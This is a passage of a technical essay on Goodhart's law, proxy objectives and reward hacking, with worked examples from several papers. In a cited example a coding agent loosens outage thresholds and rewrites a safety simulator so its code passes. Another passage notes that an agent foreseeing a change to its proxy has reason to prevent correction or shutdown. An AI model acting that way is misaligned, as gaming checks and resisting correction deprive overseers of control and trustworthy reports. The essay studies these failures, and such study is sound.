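- The cost of another unit of any attribute never drops below some fixed positive number.

If the agent keeps moving in one direction, it must lower some attributes, because resources are too limited to raise them all forever. U becomes less and less sensitive to the attributes the agent raises, but not to those it lowers. Eventually each unit of resources the agent moves reduces U by at least a fixed amount, so U falls without limit.

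For example, let U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, with the same pool of 20. Each extra unit of a good is worth half as much as the one before. An agent starts at x = y = 10, where U is about 1.998. If it maximises V = x, U falls to about 1 when y can't go below zero, about −30 when y can fall to −5, and about −1,022 when y can fall to −10. This supports Armstrong's view that we should fear Goodhart's law largely because our values have diminishing returns, although the size of the loss also depends on the lower bound on y.

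### Safe pairs in this model

If Compactness holds, every proxy that omits an attribute becomes unsafe once that attribute can fall far enough. So a pair can stay safe for arbitrarily low minimums only if Compactness fails. Because U and C are continuous, the set in the definition always includes its boundary, so Compactness fails exactly when the set extends to infinity for some u.

Neth's example with U = x + 2y, V = y and x + y at most 5 is such a case. Let b be the minimum of x. The agent ends with x = b and y = 5 − b, so

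U = b + 2(5 − b) = 10 − b.

This is 10 if b is 0, 15 if b is −5, and 110 if b is −100, which is the best attainable U in each case. The lower the omitted attribute can fall, the better the result, because the agent trades each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Compactness fails because the agent can keep lowering x and raising y forever without exceeding the limit or reducing U.

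A proxy can still be unsafe when Compactness fails. If the agent in the same world maximises x instead, and y can fall to b, it ends with x = 5 − b, so U = 5 + b, which has no lower limit as b falls. When Compactness fails, Theorem 2 guarantees only that some proxy and some path avoid unlimited loss, whereas a safe pair has to avoid failure on every path. Even on the path that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct for the proof, U only returns repeatedly to at least u, and it may drop in between.

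For two goods in a linear world, we can find the safe proxies directly. Let x + y be at most R, let U = x + ky, and let V = x. If the minimum of y is b, U ends at

(R − b) + kb = R + (k − 1)b.

As b falls, this falls without limit if k is more than 1 and rises without limit if k is less than 1. Since both goods use the same amount of resources per unit, optimising the proxy avoids Goodhart failure however low the minimums are if and only if the good it counts is at least as sensitive as the good it omits. With diminishing returns, the good that V counts may be more sensitive at first but will not remain so.

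Another kind of safe pair can arise when each extra unit of an attribute uses fewer resources than the last, as with copies of a computer program. Suppose the constraint is C(x, y) = x/(1 + x) + y ≤ 1, with x and y at least zero. An agent maximising V = x must let y fall towards zero, but x grows without limit and so does U = x + 2y. C is strictly increasing, as the model requires, but the constraint puts no upper limit on x. The third condition in Proposition 1 rules out constraints of this kind.

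Lower bounds can also make a pair safe when Compactness holds. In Neth's example, 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, U = x + 2y and V = y. If x can't go below zero, an agent that starts at x = 0 and y = 3 and maximises V raises U from 6 to about 7.17, the best attainable value. If x can fall to −5, the same agent with the same two functions lowers U to about 3.61.

### What Compactness misses

Neth objects to Compactness from two directions. One objection is that it doesn't guarantee that U ends below its starting value. Consider again the world where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Compactness holds there, but with minimums of zero, maximising V = x reduces U = x + y from some starting points and not from others. An agent that gives up y only when it has to would pass through these states:

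| Stage | From (3, 3) | U | From (2, 2) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Resources just used up | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Later | (4, 2) | 6 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| V at its maximum | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Both agents end at y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, because 2⁰ = 1 leaves 19 for 2ˣ, and log₂ 19 is about 4.25. Theorem 2 doesn't distinguish between the two agents, since it covers only what would happen if y could fall further.

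The other objection is that Compactness excludes every true utility that has a lower limit. If U is never below some number m, take u = m. The set in the definition then contains every state with C(s) ≤ 0, and it extends to infinity because the agent can always lower an attribute without breaking the cost limit. But a lower limit on U doesn't prevent failure. Neth replaces x + y with the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))), which ranks states in the same order and stays between 0 and 1. Starting at (3, 3), an agent maximising x still ends at (4.25, 0), and U falls from about 0.9975 to about 0.986. Anyone who rejects unbounded utility functions because of problems like Lin's must also accept that Compactness never holds for anything people value.

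I think Theorem 2 is best understood as a result about unlimited loss. It doesn't apply to a bounded U, because such a U can't fall without limit. Goodhart failure only requires U to fall below its starting value, so the conditions for it must involve either the best state or the starting state. Neth gives one condition of each kind.

Minimal Balance holds if, in every attainable state where U is at its maximum, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, an agent that maximises V ends with all omitted attributes at their minimum. It therefore can't end in a state where U is at its maximum, and the result is at least a shortfall.

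Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum in the starting state and every attainable state where that attribute is at its minimum has lower U than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies Goodhart failure.

In the table above, every state with y = 0 has U of at most 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), where U is 6, and fails from (2, 2), where U is 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases because the best state is at x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, where U is about 6.64.

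The three conditions also differ in how much they assume about the numbers that U assigns to states:

| Condition | What it implies for a proxy that omits something | Changes to U that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Unlimited loss if the omitted attribute can fall far enough | Multiplying U by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Minimal Balance | U ends below its best attainable value | Any change that keeps the same best states |
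| Actual Balance | U ends below its starting value | Any change that keeps the ranking of states |

So to accept Actual Balance, someone needs only an opinion about which states are better. They don't have to believe, for example, that one state improves on the status quo twice as much as another does.

To assess how plausible Actual Balance is, Neth imagines an academic department that maximises its number of publications, a measure that leaves out how significant each paper is. The department might do better overall by publishing more papers of slightly lower significance, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers will make up for it. Neth also compares attributes to people bargaining over a fixed amount of resources. A proxy represents only some of these people, and a reasonable bargain wouldn't leave the others with nothing.

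The bargaining argument seems weak to me because attributes, unlike people, have no claim to a share. If U = 2x + y, giving nothing to y is the right answer. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it states that minimising an omitted attribute would be worse than the status quo. But this also makes it useful for examining a particular proxy, because we can ask what the proxy leaves out and whether we would accept the complete loss of any of those things in return for as much as possible of the rest.

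Actual Balance is sufficient for failure but not necessary. Suppose x + y + z can be at most 10, U = x + 3y + z, and V = x + y/2. From x = y = z = 3, where U is 15, the agent goes to x = 10, and U falls to 10. But Actual Balance doesn't hold, because U is 30 when y = 10 and z = 0. The agent fails here because V gives y too little weight, not just because V omits z.

Neth also measures how much utility is lost by optimising the proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the best attainable U minus the U that the proxy leads to, and actual proxy loss is the starting U minus that same U. In the world with 2ˣ + 2ʸ, ideal proxy loss is about 2.40 from either start, while actual proxy loss is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Finding and maximising the true utility is worthwhile if the effort would use up less utility than the ideal proxy loss.

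### Proxies that count everything but weigh it wrongly

A designer might avoid Theorem 1 by listing every attribute, but the proxy can still give them the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which are continuous and increase with every attribute that U depends on.

An agent maximising such a proxy always ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute means lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the attainable states form a bounded set, every point on the frontier (which here includes limits of attainable states) is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy. So all tradeoff proxies are safe exactly when every state on the frontier is at least as good as the starting state.

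From (2, 2) in Neth's world, every tradeoff proxy is therefore safe, because the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, where U is about 4.25. From (3, 3), it depends on the weights. Let V = x + wy, where the correct weight w is 1:

| Weight w on y | Final state | Final U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 1/10 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
| 1/4 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 1/2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
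| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |

A designer who starts at (3, 3) can get the weight w wrong by a factor of four in either direction without causing failure. Including y at a tenth of its value isn't enough to avoid failure, but it does less harm than leaving y out. In a linear world, by contrast, a small change in w can move the agent from one corner to the other. If x + y is at most 20, a weight slightly below 1 leads to x = 20 and a weight slightly above 1 leads to y = 20.

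Cross and colleagues have a more pessimistic result for proxies that designers test by comparing them with U. The world is now an n-dimensional cube, and U and V are continuous functions with values from 0 to 1. For any tolerance and any small probability, some proxy V stays within the tolerance of U, except in a part of the cube that the test will sample with less than that probability, and yet has its only maximum at the state where U is lowest. They construct V by adding a narrow spike to U at that state.

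A continuous proxy can therefore match U almost everywhere and still be as bad as possible. Limiting steepness would exclude the narrowest spikes, but this helps less as the number of dimensions grows. If U and V both change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and V is 1 where U is 0, they must differ by more than 0.1 everywhere within 0.225 of that point. On a line from 0 to 1, random tests would soon find a region that size. In ten dimensions, it fills less than 0.04% of the cube, and in a hundred dimensions, less than one part in 10³⁴.

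The result shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked proxy isn't very natural, and that working out how often training would produce one requires assumptions about which functions training favours.

### Holding the omitted attributes still

A designer can restrict how the agent changes the attributes that the proxy omits, instead of improving the proxy. Under the simplest such restriction, covered by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2, the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Let V be U with those starting values filled in. V equals U in every state the agent may now enter, so any gain in V is an equal gain in U.

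Suppose an agent starts at (3, 3) in Neth's world, must keep y at 3, and optimises the proxy V = x + 3. It raises x to about 3.58 and stops, with U at about 6.58, slightly below the best attainable value of 6.64. In Isnasene's example, where U = x + 2y and the agent starts at x = 2 and y = 10, it stops at x = 10 with U at 30. The best attainable value is 40, so the shortfall is larger, but failure is impossible.

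This is a precise version of the idea that a proxy is harmless if the agent doesn't change the rest of the world. Unlike Isnasene's condition, it doesn't require V to grow without limit, and it involves no discontinuities. The attributes that V counts can change as much as resources allow.

But the designer still needs to know part of U. If V counts two or more attributes, it must weigh them correctly against each other with everything else at its existing level. If V counts only one, any increasing function of that attribute works.

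A bigger difficulty, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, is that the designer usually can't list the omitted attributes for the agent, because nobody has thought of them or can measure them. Penalties for changing the world are meant to protect these unknown attributes by limiting change in general, but they have the measurement problems that Armstrong and Levinstein encountered.

The model also has only one actor. In the real world, an agent strictly required to keep an attribute constant might undo other people's changes to it, including improvements. In Neth's world, if the agent starts with its resources fully used, it can't do anything, because any increase in x would require a decrease in y.

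The restriction doesn't have to hold perfectly. If U = x + 2y and each extra unit of x reduces y by d, U changes by 1 − 2d, so it still rises as long as d is less than a half. But a designer can't work out how large d can safely be without knowing the value of the omitted attribute y.

### Changing the proxy over time

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy, a person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at what has happened so far and either gives the agent a proxy or switches the agent off.

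This doesn't guarantee any benefit if the agent can be wasteful, because it might destroy an enormous amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in V before the person can react. The best result the person can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching the agent off immediately.

The picture improves if the agent is efficient, which roughly means that it never changes an attribute more than it needs to for a given gain in V. It may still take resources from omitted attributes, but only to spend them on those that V counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person should then build the proxy from the most sensitive attributes, with the current values of the others filled in. Near the current state, every efficient gain in V is also a gain in U, because resources move from attributes where they buy little utility to attributes where they buy more. (This result and the next assume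 that U has no increasing returns and C no falling marginal costs.)

In Neth's world, the scarcer good is always the more sensitive one. At x = 4 and y = 2, where U is 6, the person should set V = y. The agent raises y and lowers x, and U increases until both goods are at about 3.32. If the person does nothing at that point, U falls. It is back to 6 at x = 2 and y = 4, and ends at about 4.25.

How often the person intervenes therefore matters. Suppose the agent raises its target by one unit between interventions. At y = 3, y is still the more sensitive good, so the person leaves the proxy unchanged. At the next intervention y is 4 and x is 2, and the person switches to V = x. The agent reverses direction, and two interventions later it is back at x = 4 and y = 2. U keeps rising and falling between 6 and 6.64 unless the person switches the agent off. If the agent moved only 0.1 between interventions,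 it would stay close to the best state. Flo, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the agent can reverse its changes.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. It also shows that, for any number of bits, there is a proxy that improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

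Replacing the proxy at each interval leads to the best attainable state if the agent also keeps all omitted attributes constant. Each time, the person chooses a proxy that counts only the attributes to which utility is most and least sensitive. For example, let U = √x + √y + √z, with 14 units of resources in total, and start at (1, 4, 9), where U is 6. U is most sensitive to x because x is the smallest amount.

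1. The first proxy counts x and z. The agent moves resources from z to x until both are 5, and U rises to about 6.472.
2. Now y is the most sensitive, at 4, and x and z are tied. A proxy that counts x and y brings both to 4.5, and U rises to about 6.479.
3. Further exchanges bring all three towards 14/3, where U is about 6.481, the best attainable value.

Neth has four objections to this procedure. The person must be able to measure every attribute, since the proxy might need to include any of them at some point. They must also know how sensitive each attribute is, which requires knowledge of U. The agent must keep the other attributes constant. The proof also assumes Compactness, which rules out bounded utility functions. If the person could measure every attribute and knew how sensitive each one was, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy.

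The objection about Compactness is the least serious, because the procedure can work without it. In the example with square roots, U can't fall below zero as long as the amounts aren't negative, and the procedure still reaches the best state. The objections about measurement are stronger, but the person doesn't always need exact figures. To choose a proxy with a single attribute, they only need to know which attribute currently offers the most for the resources it takes. People often know that they need sleep more than money without being able to put a number on either. This doesn't help with an attribute that nobody has noticed. Neth's own suggestion is less demanding, which is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy.

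All of these methods also require an agent that lets people change its proxy or switch it off. An agent that maximises its current V and foresees the change has a reason to prevent it, just as Everitt and colleagues' rock-gathering agent had a reason to avoid the user who would correct it.

Developers of language models already replace proxies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model (V) is trained to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As training changes the language model, its answers become unlike those that people compared, so developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. *CARE* (2026) describes this as the standard remedy, though costly and slow. For systems that grade answers against written criteria, it proposes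 the equivalent remedy of revising the criteria as the model finds ways to exploit them.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well repeated updates work in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores as U, in place of human judgements, and trained much smaller reward models to imitate that model. They then trained a language model on these proxies for four rounds, with new comparisons in each round.

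The gap between V and U shrank with each round, mostly in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the language model from its original state each time. After one round, U fell below zero when training took the model far from its original behaviour, but after four rounds with restarts it stayed positive.

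Without restarts, a new proxy often couldn't repair the damage. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's language model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average U didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The model had lost much of the variety in its answers and had little left to learn from, whereas the agent in Neth's world could always move resources back from one good to the other.

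## Theorems about agents that choose among policies

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent moves directly from one state of the world to another. An agent trained by reinforcement learning instead chooses a policy, and the result may depend partly on chance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study which proxies are safe for such an agent. U and V are now reward functions, which assign a number to each action in each state, and a policy's score is its expected total reward.

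A pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy and lowers expected true utility. In symbols, there must be two policies π and π′ with

E(V | π′) > E(V | π) and E(U | π′) < E(U | π).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. The definition is symmetric in U and V, because switching back from π′ to π raises U and lowers V. A pair can be unhackable even if one function gives equal value to two policies that the other values differently, so a constant reward function is unhackable with every reward function.

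Suppose a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. To raise the proxy value V, the robot must clean at least one more of the attic and bedroom. Even if it stops cleaning the kitchen in exchange, the owner is no worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic gives a higher V than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth half as much to the owner.

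A proxy can also ignore some differences in value and still be unhackable. If three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the number of clean rooms is an unhackable proxy, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. Raising the last room's value to 3 makes the proxy hackable, because that room alone is then worth more than the other two together.

These proxies are unhackable only because this robot can't pick a plan at random. If it could, the proxy that ignores the kitchen would be hackable. Cleaning the attic and kitchen for certain gives a proxy value of V = 1 and a true utility of U = 2. A 60% chance of cleaning the attic and bedroom, with a 40% chance of cleaning nothing, raises V to 1.2 but lowers U to 1.2.

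### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

A policy's visit count for an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, usually with later times counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state. If a robot's policy has visit counts of 3 for cleaning the attic and 2 for cleaning the kitchen, with rewards of 2 and 5, its expected reward is 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16.

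Expected reward is therefore linear in the visit counts, even if the reward changes sharply from one state to the next. This linearity makes unhackability so hard to satisfy, as a drawing with two axes can show.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, with probabilities a, b and c. Since c = 1 − a − b, each policy is a point (a, b) in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If A, B and C have true utilities 10, 5 and 0 and proxy utilities 10, 0 and 0, then a policy's expected true utility is U = 10a + 5b and its expected proxy utility is V = 10a.

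Policies with equal V lie on a vertical line, and policies with equal U lie on a line that slopes down to the right. The two lines through the policy a = 0.2, b = 0.4, where V = 2 and U = 4, divide the triangle into four wedges. Both functions are higher than at this policy in one wedge and lower in the opposite wedge. In each of the other two, one function is higher and the other is lower. For example, the policy a = 0.3, b = 0.1 is to the right of the vertical line but below the sloping one, so V rises to 3 and U falls to 3.5.

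Changing the proxy rotates its line. As V's line gets closer to U's, the wedges where U and V disagree narrow, but they disappear only when the two lines coincide. V then either increases in the same direction as U, so that both rank all policies identically, or in the opposite direction, so that every gain in V is a loss in U. Otherwise, U and V avoid disagreement only if one of them is constant.

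Skalse and colleagues prove that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, a pair of reward functions is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if the two rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

An agent in a hallway that tosses a coin once and then always goes left or always goes right behaves differently from one that tosses a coin at every step. A policy that chooses afresh at each step can't reproduce the first behaviour, so mixing two policies' action probabilities doesn't simply average their visit counts. But the visit counts of policies that choose afresh still fill a solid region, and the argument about crossing lines works inside it.

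The region can be as small as you like, because the wedges start at the point where the lines cross. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only policies whose expected V is within some small distance of the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, since each of these sets contains a small solid region.

Many of the safe pairs described earlier are hackable by this definition. With U = 2x + y and V = x, moving from x = 2 and y = 10 to x = 3 and y = 0 raises V but lowers U from 14 to 6. Even V = log(U), which ranks all certain outcomes exactly as U does, is hackable if the agent can also choose gambles. In base 10, an even chance of U = 1 or U = 100 has an expected V of 1 and an expected U of 50.5. Switching to a certain U of 20 raises expected V to about 1.3 but lowers expected U to 20.

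### When there are only finitely many policies

Now suppose the agent must choose A, B or C outright. The triangle shrinks to its three corners, and there may be no policy in the wedges where U and V disagree. With U still at 10, 5 and 0, here are four possible proxies:

| Proxy | A | B | C | Relation to U | U where V is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | 10 | 0 | 0 | Unhackable | 10 |
| V₂ | 10 | 10 | 0 | Unhackable | 10 or 5 |
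| V₃ | 10 | 0 | 5 | Hackable | 10 |
| V₄ | 5 | 0 | 10 | Hackable | 0 |

V₁ and V₂ are simplifications of U, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. A simplification treats as equal at least one pair of policies that U distinguishes between. It never reverses U's preferences or distinguishes between policies that U treats as equal. V₁ treats B and C as equal, and V₂ treats A and B as equal.

Three policies have 13 possible rankings if we allow ties. Only four of them are unhackable with U: U's own ranking, the rankings of V₁ and V₂, and a tie between all three policies.

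We can find a simplification by starting with V = U and gradually lowering the value of B from 5. The ranking stays the same until B reaches 0 and ties with C. Below 0, the proxy ranks C above B, and the pair U and V is hackable. The general proof similarly changes U gradually into its negative, along a path that avoids constant functions, and stops at the first tie. With finitely many policies there must be a first tie, and no preference has been reversed by then.

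For almost any finite set of policies, every U has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as U does. The original theorem required only that two of the policies have different visit counts, which is slightly too weak. If there are just two policies and U ranks one higher, a proxy can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, so no proxy qualifies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line.

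A simplification is harder to find than an unhackable proxy, since it must also preserve U's ties. Suppose an agent in one of two rooms decides at each step which room to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, stay put, or switch every time. If both rooms are equally likely starting points and each step counts half as much as the one before, the expected rewards always satisfy

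3 × stay + switch = 2 × left + 2 × right.

Therefore, no reward function can rank both staying and switching above the other two policies. Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 strict rankings are possible. Each of these has exactly two simplifications that don't tie all four policies, and each of those two ties one pair. Neither can be simplified further without tying all four, because if three policies are tied, the equation forces the fourth to tie with them.

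Some infinite sets of policies also allow simplifications. If the agent can choose A or any mixture of B and C, V₁ remains unhackable, because V₁ is 0 and U is at most 5 for every such mixture. If the agent can also choose mixtures of A and C, V₁ becomes hackable again, because moving from B to a mixture with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C raises V₁ from 0 to 1 but lowers U from 5 to 1.

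### Hackable pairs can be safe

Calling a proxy V hackable means only that U can fall as V rises. In the table, V₃ is hackable because switching from B to C raises V₃ and lowers U. But an agent that maximises V₃ ends at A, which has the highest U, so the pair of U and V₃ is safe. V₄ is also hackable, and maximising it leads to C, the worst policy.

An unhackable pair can also be unsafe, but only because of ties. An agent that starts at A and maximises V₂ may switch to B, which has the same V₂ but half the U. An unhackable pair is safe if some policy has a higher expected V than the starting policy, because every policy close enough to the maximum also has a higher V than the start and so can't have a lower U.

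The definition also doesn't account for the size of the loss. Let V = 10a + 4.9b in the triangle, so that the proxy undervalues B by 2%. The pair is hackable, but U − V is always between 0 and 0.1, so U can't fall by more than 0.1 while V rises. With V₁, the losses shrink as V₁ approaches its maximum. Among policies with a V₁ of at least 9.9, no increase in V₁ can lower U by more than 0.05.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, since going back to the dishes would raise the proxy V and lower the true utility U. A robot is unlikely to discover such a policy while it learns to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about simple policies with a low V and a high U, because an agent may find these early in training. Its designers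 may then trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers U.

They nevertheless conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before deployment. The advice is sensible, but we can't infer from the theorem how often optimisation will cause harm. Karwowski and colleagues have studied that question experimentally.

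*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to Goodhart failure. It applies only to proxies that correlate with U under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises V has a lower expected U than the reference policy. If the reference policy represents the starting point, this is nearly the definition of Goodhart failure used here, except that it requires the correlation.

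### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that the agent will find the policy with the highest expected V, and asks how much the designer must convey about U to prevent a disaster. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

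An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or U. A randomly initialised neural network is one example, and a robot controlled by it will probably fall over and stay there. The contemporary value is the highest expected U that any uninformed policy achieves. It has this name because it is roughly the U people have before they deploy a capable agent.

An uninformed reward also contains no information about the environment or U, but a capable agent maximises it. The reward might be a randomly initialised network that scores camera images. A superintelligent robot would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and those images may look nothing like the world we know. The primordial value is the best expected U that an agent can achieve by maximising an uninformed reward.

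U lies between −1 and 1, and the paper assumes that the primordial value isn't negative. The theorem needs three numbers:

- q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the U that the agent achieves by maximising the best uninformed reward.
- t is a safety threshold between q and the contemporary value. An expected U below t counts as catastrophic.
- a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

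If an agent that knows its environment and maximises V achieves an expected U of at least t, then V must contain at least

(1/a) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about U. A designer who describes U in a message of fixed length must use at least this many bits.

Suppose t = 0.5, q = 0.01 and a is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33, so V needs at least 2.33 million bits.

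An example shows where the two factors come from. A designer writes a ranked list of good outcomes, and the agent aims for the first one it can attain. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent will go through about a million entries before it finds one, so the list must be about that long. The expression in brackets is roughly the number of bits needed to specify each entry. If one outcome in a hundred is good, picking out an entry that is certain to be good takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If half the entries may be bad, each takes only 2.33 bits.

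But 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, which is roughly a short novel in plain text. The numbers become much larger only if a or q is far smaller:

| q | Bits per entry | Total if a is one in a million | Total if a is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.29 megabytes | 0.29 terabytes |
| One in a million | 8.97 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 megabytes | 21 terabytes |

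The total is inversely proportional to a but grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. It then multiplies this by the millions or billions of outcomes the list would need. However, each entry only has to pick out some acceptable history, not specify every detail of one, and this takes terabytes only if acceptable histories are almost unimaginably rare.

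### The assumption that outcomes are independent

The theorem also assumes that U assigns values to outcomes independently, as if each value were drawn separately at random, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Nobody's values are like this, since a good world is still good if one grain of sand is moved, and a short description such as "everyone is healthy" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

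The paper partly relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that the agent knows. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and values are still independent across groups. The bound stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable group. If an agent could reach some outcome in one of the groups half the time, the bound would be less than five bits with t = 0.5 and q = 0.01.

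*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that grouping outcomes won't help much in practice. If policies have predictable results, and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a group is no more attainable than any one of its members, and the bound is as large as before. That assumption may be reasonable for small groups of very similar outcomes. It is much less plausible for a broad group such as "everyone is healthy", which could come about in so many ways that a capable agent might reach it even if most of them were blocked. The paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

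Another assumption is that U is independent of what the environment makes attainable. People's values don't fit this perfectly either. We evolved to need oxygen on a planet that has plenty of it, so the outcomes we value are more attainable than chance would suggest.

The bound also assumes that the designer fixes V before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who can answer questions as the agent goes along doesn't have to prepare for every situation. For these reasons, the theorem is most convincing as an explanation of how a fixed proxy can fail because it has to cover too many situations, but its estimates of the number of bits aren't reliable for human values.

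### Why a little optimisation can still help

The same paper's other result, mentioned earlier, is that a proxy with very little information can still help if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. To model such an agent, start with an even mixture of all the best uninformed policies. The agent may move away from this mixture to raise expected V, but it pays a penalty for doing so. If λ is the weight on V relative to the penalty, each policy's probability becomes proportional to e^(λ × its expected V). At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows, the agent concentrates on the policies with the highest V. (Developers of language models use a similar penalty for moving away from a base policy.)

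With a suitable proxy and a small enough positive λ, the agent does better on average than the contemporary value. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they actually are.

The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of U plus independent noise, such as V = 0.1 × U + noise. Suppose there are two uninformed policies, which would give U = 0.8 and U = 0.2 in the actual environment. An even mixture of them gives an expected U of 0.5, with a variance of 0.09. As λ starts to rise from zero, expected U rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 per unit of λ. The noise pushes the agent towards the worse policy as often as towards the better one, so at first it cancels out on average and only the 0.1 × U term changes expected U.

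A designer can't tell from this result when to stop optimising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for certain methods of steering a model's answers after training, expected U changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, provided U is bounded and the method meets some technical conditions. So if expected U has risen and then begins to fall, more optimisation won't bring it back up, and the designer should return to the level of optimisation where it peaked. The designer must still be able to measure U well enough to notice the fall.

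### Comparing the agent with a world without it

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) abandon the primordial value, which comes from their earlier paper. They no longer want the definition of catastrophe to depend on what happens when a capable agent maximises an unrelated reward, because working that out requires knowing a lot about the environment. They replace the contemporary and primordial values with two others.

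Baseline value is the expected total U if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the expected total U of a course of events unrelated to what people want. This course of events is a random sequence of states that is independent of U and comes from the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

A result counts as catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if expected U is at most

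η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

This means doing no better than if the agent didn't exist when η = 0, and losing everything that makes the world better than an arbitrary one when η = 1. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, which is catastrophic only to a tiny degree. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition has no such scale, because it compares the agent with a single reference policy.

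One example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose opposite edges are joined. U is high near one randomly placed square and low near another. Before we know where these two squares are, the average U of every square is zero, so the orthogonal value is zero. People have already moved the world close to the good square and will keep moving it closer. With the paper's settings, staying at the starting square forever would be worth about 4.1, and further human progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8.

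An agent that achieves 6 in this world hasn't caused a Goodhart failure, because people end up better off than if everything had stayed as it was. But they would have done better without the agent. Turner worried about this kind of loss in the discussion of Armstrong's post. Under the new definition, the result is catastrophic to a degree of 1.8/7.8, or about 0.23.

Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, to show that orthogonal value is usually disastrous. Suppose a player has spent years building a city on a map with a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A program that fills every cell at random is only 12 symbols long, not counting standard opening and closing code. The random map would almost certainly contain no city, but it would also contain none of the buildings the player most hates (giant spiders, in the paper's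 example), so it would still be far better than what a malicious agent could produce.

The argument that all such short programs would destroy the city is informal. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the player's ideal city had the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological.

### Utilities for which an arbitrary world is no worse

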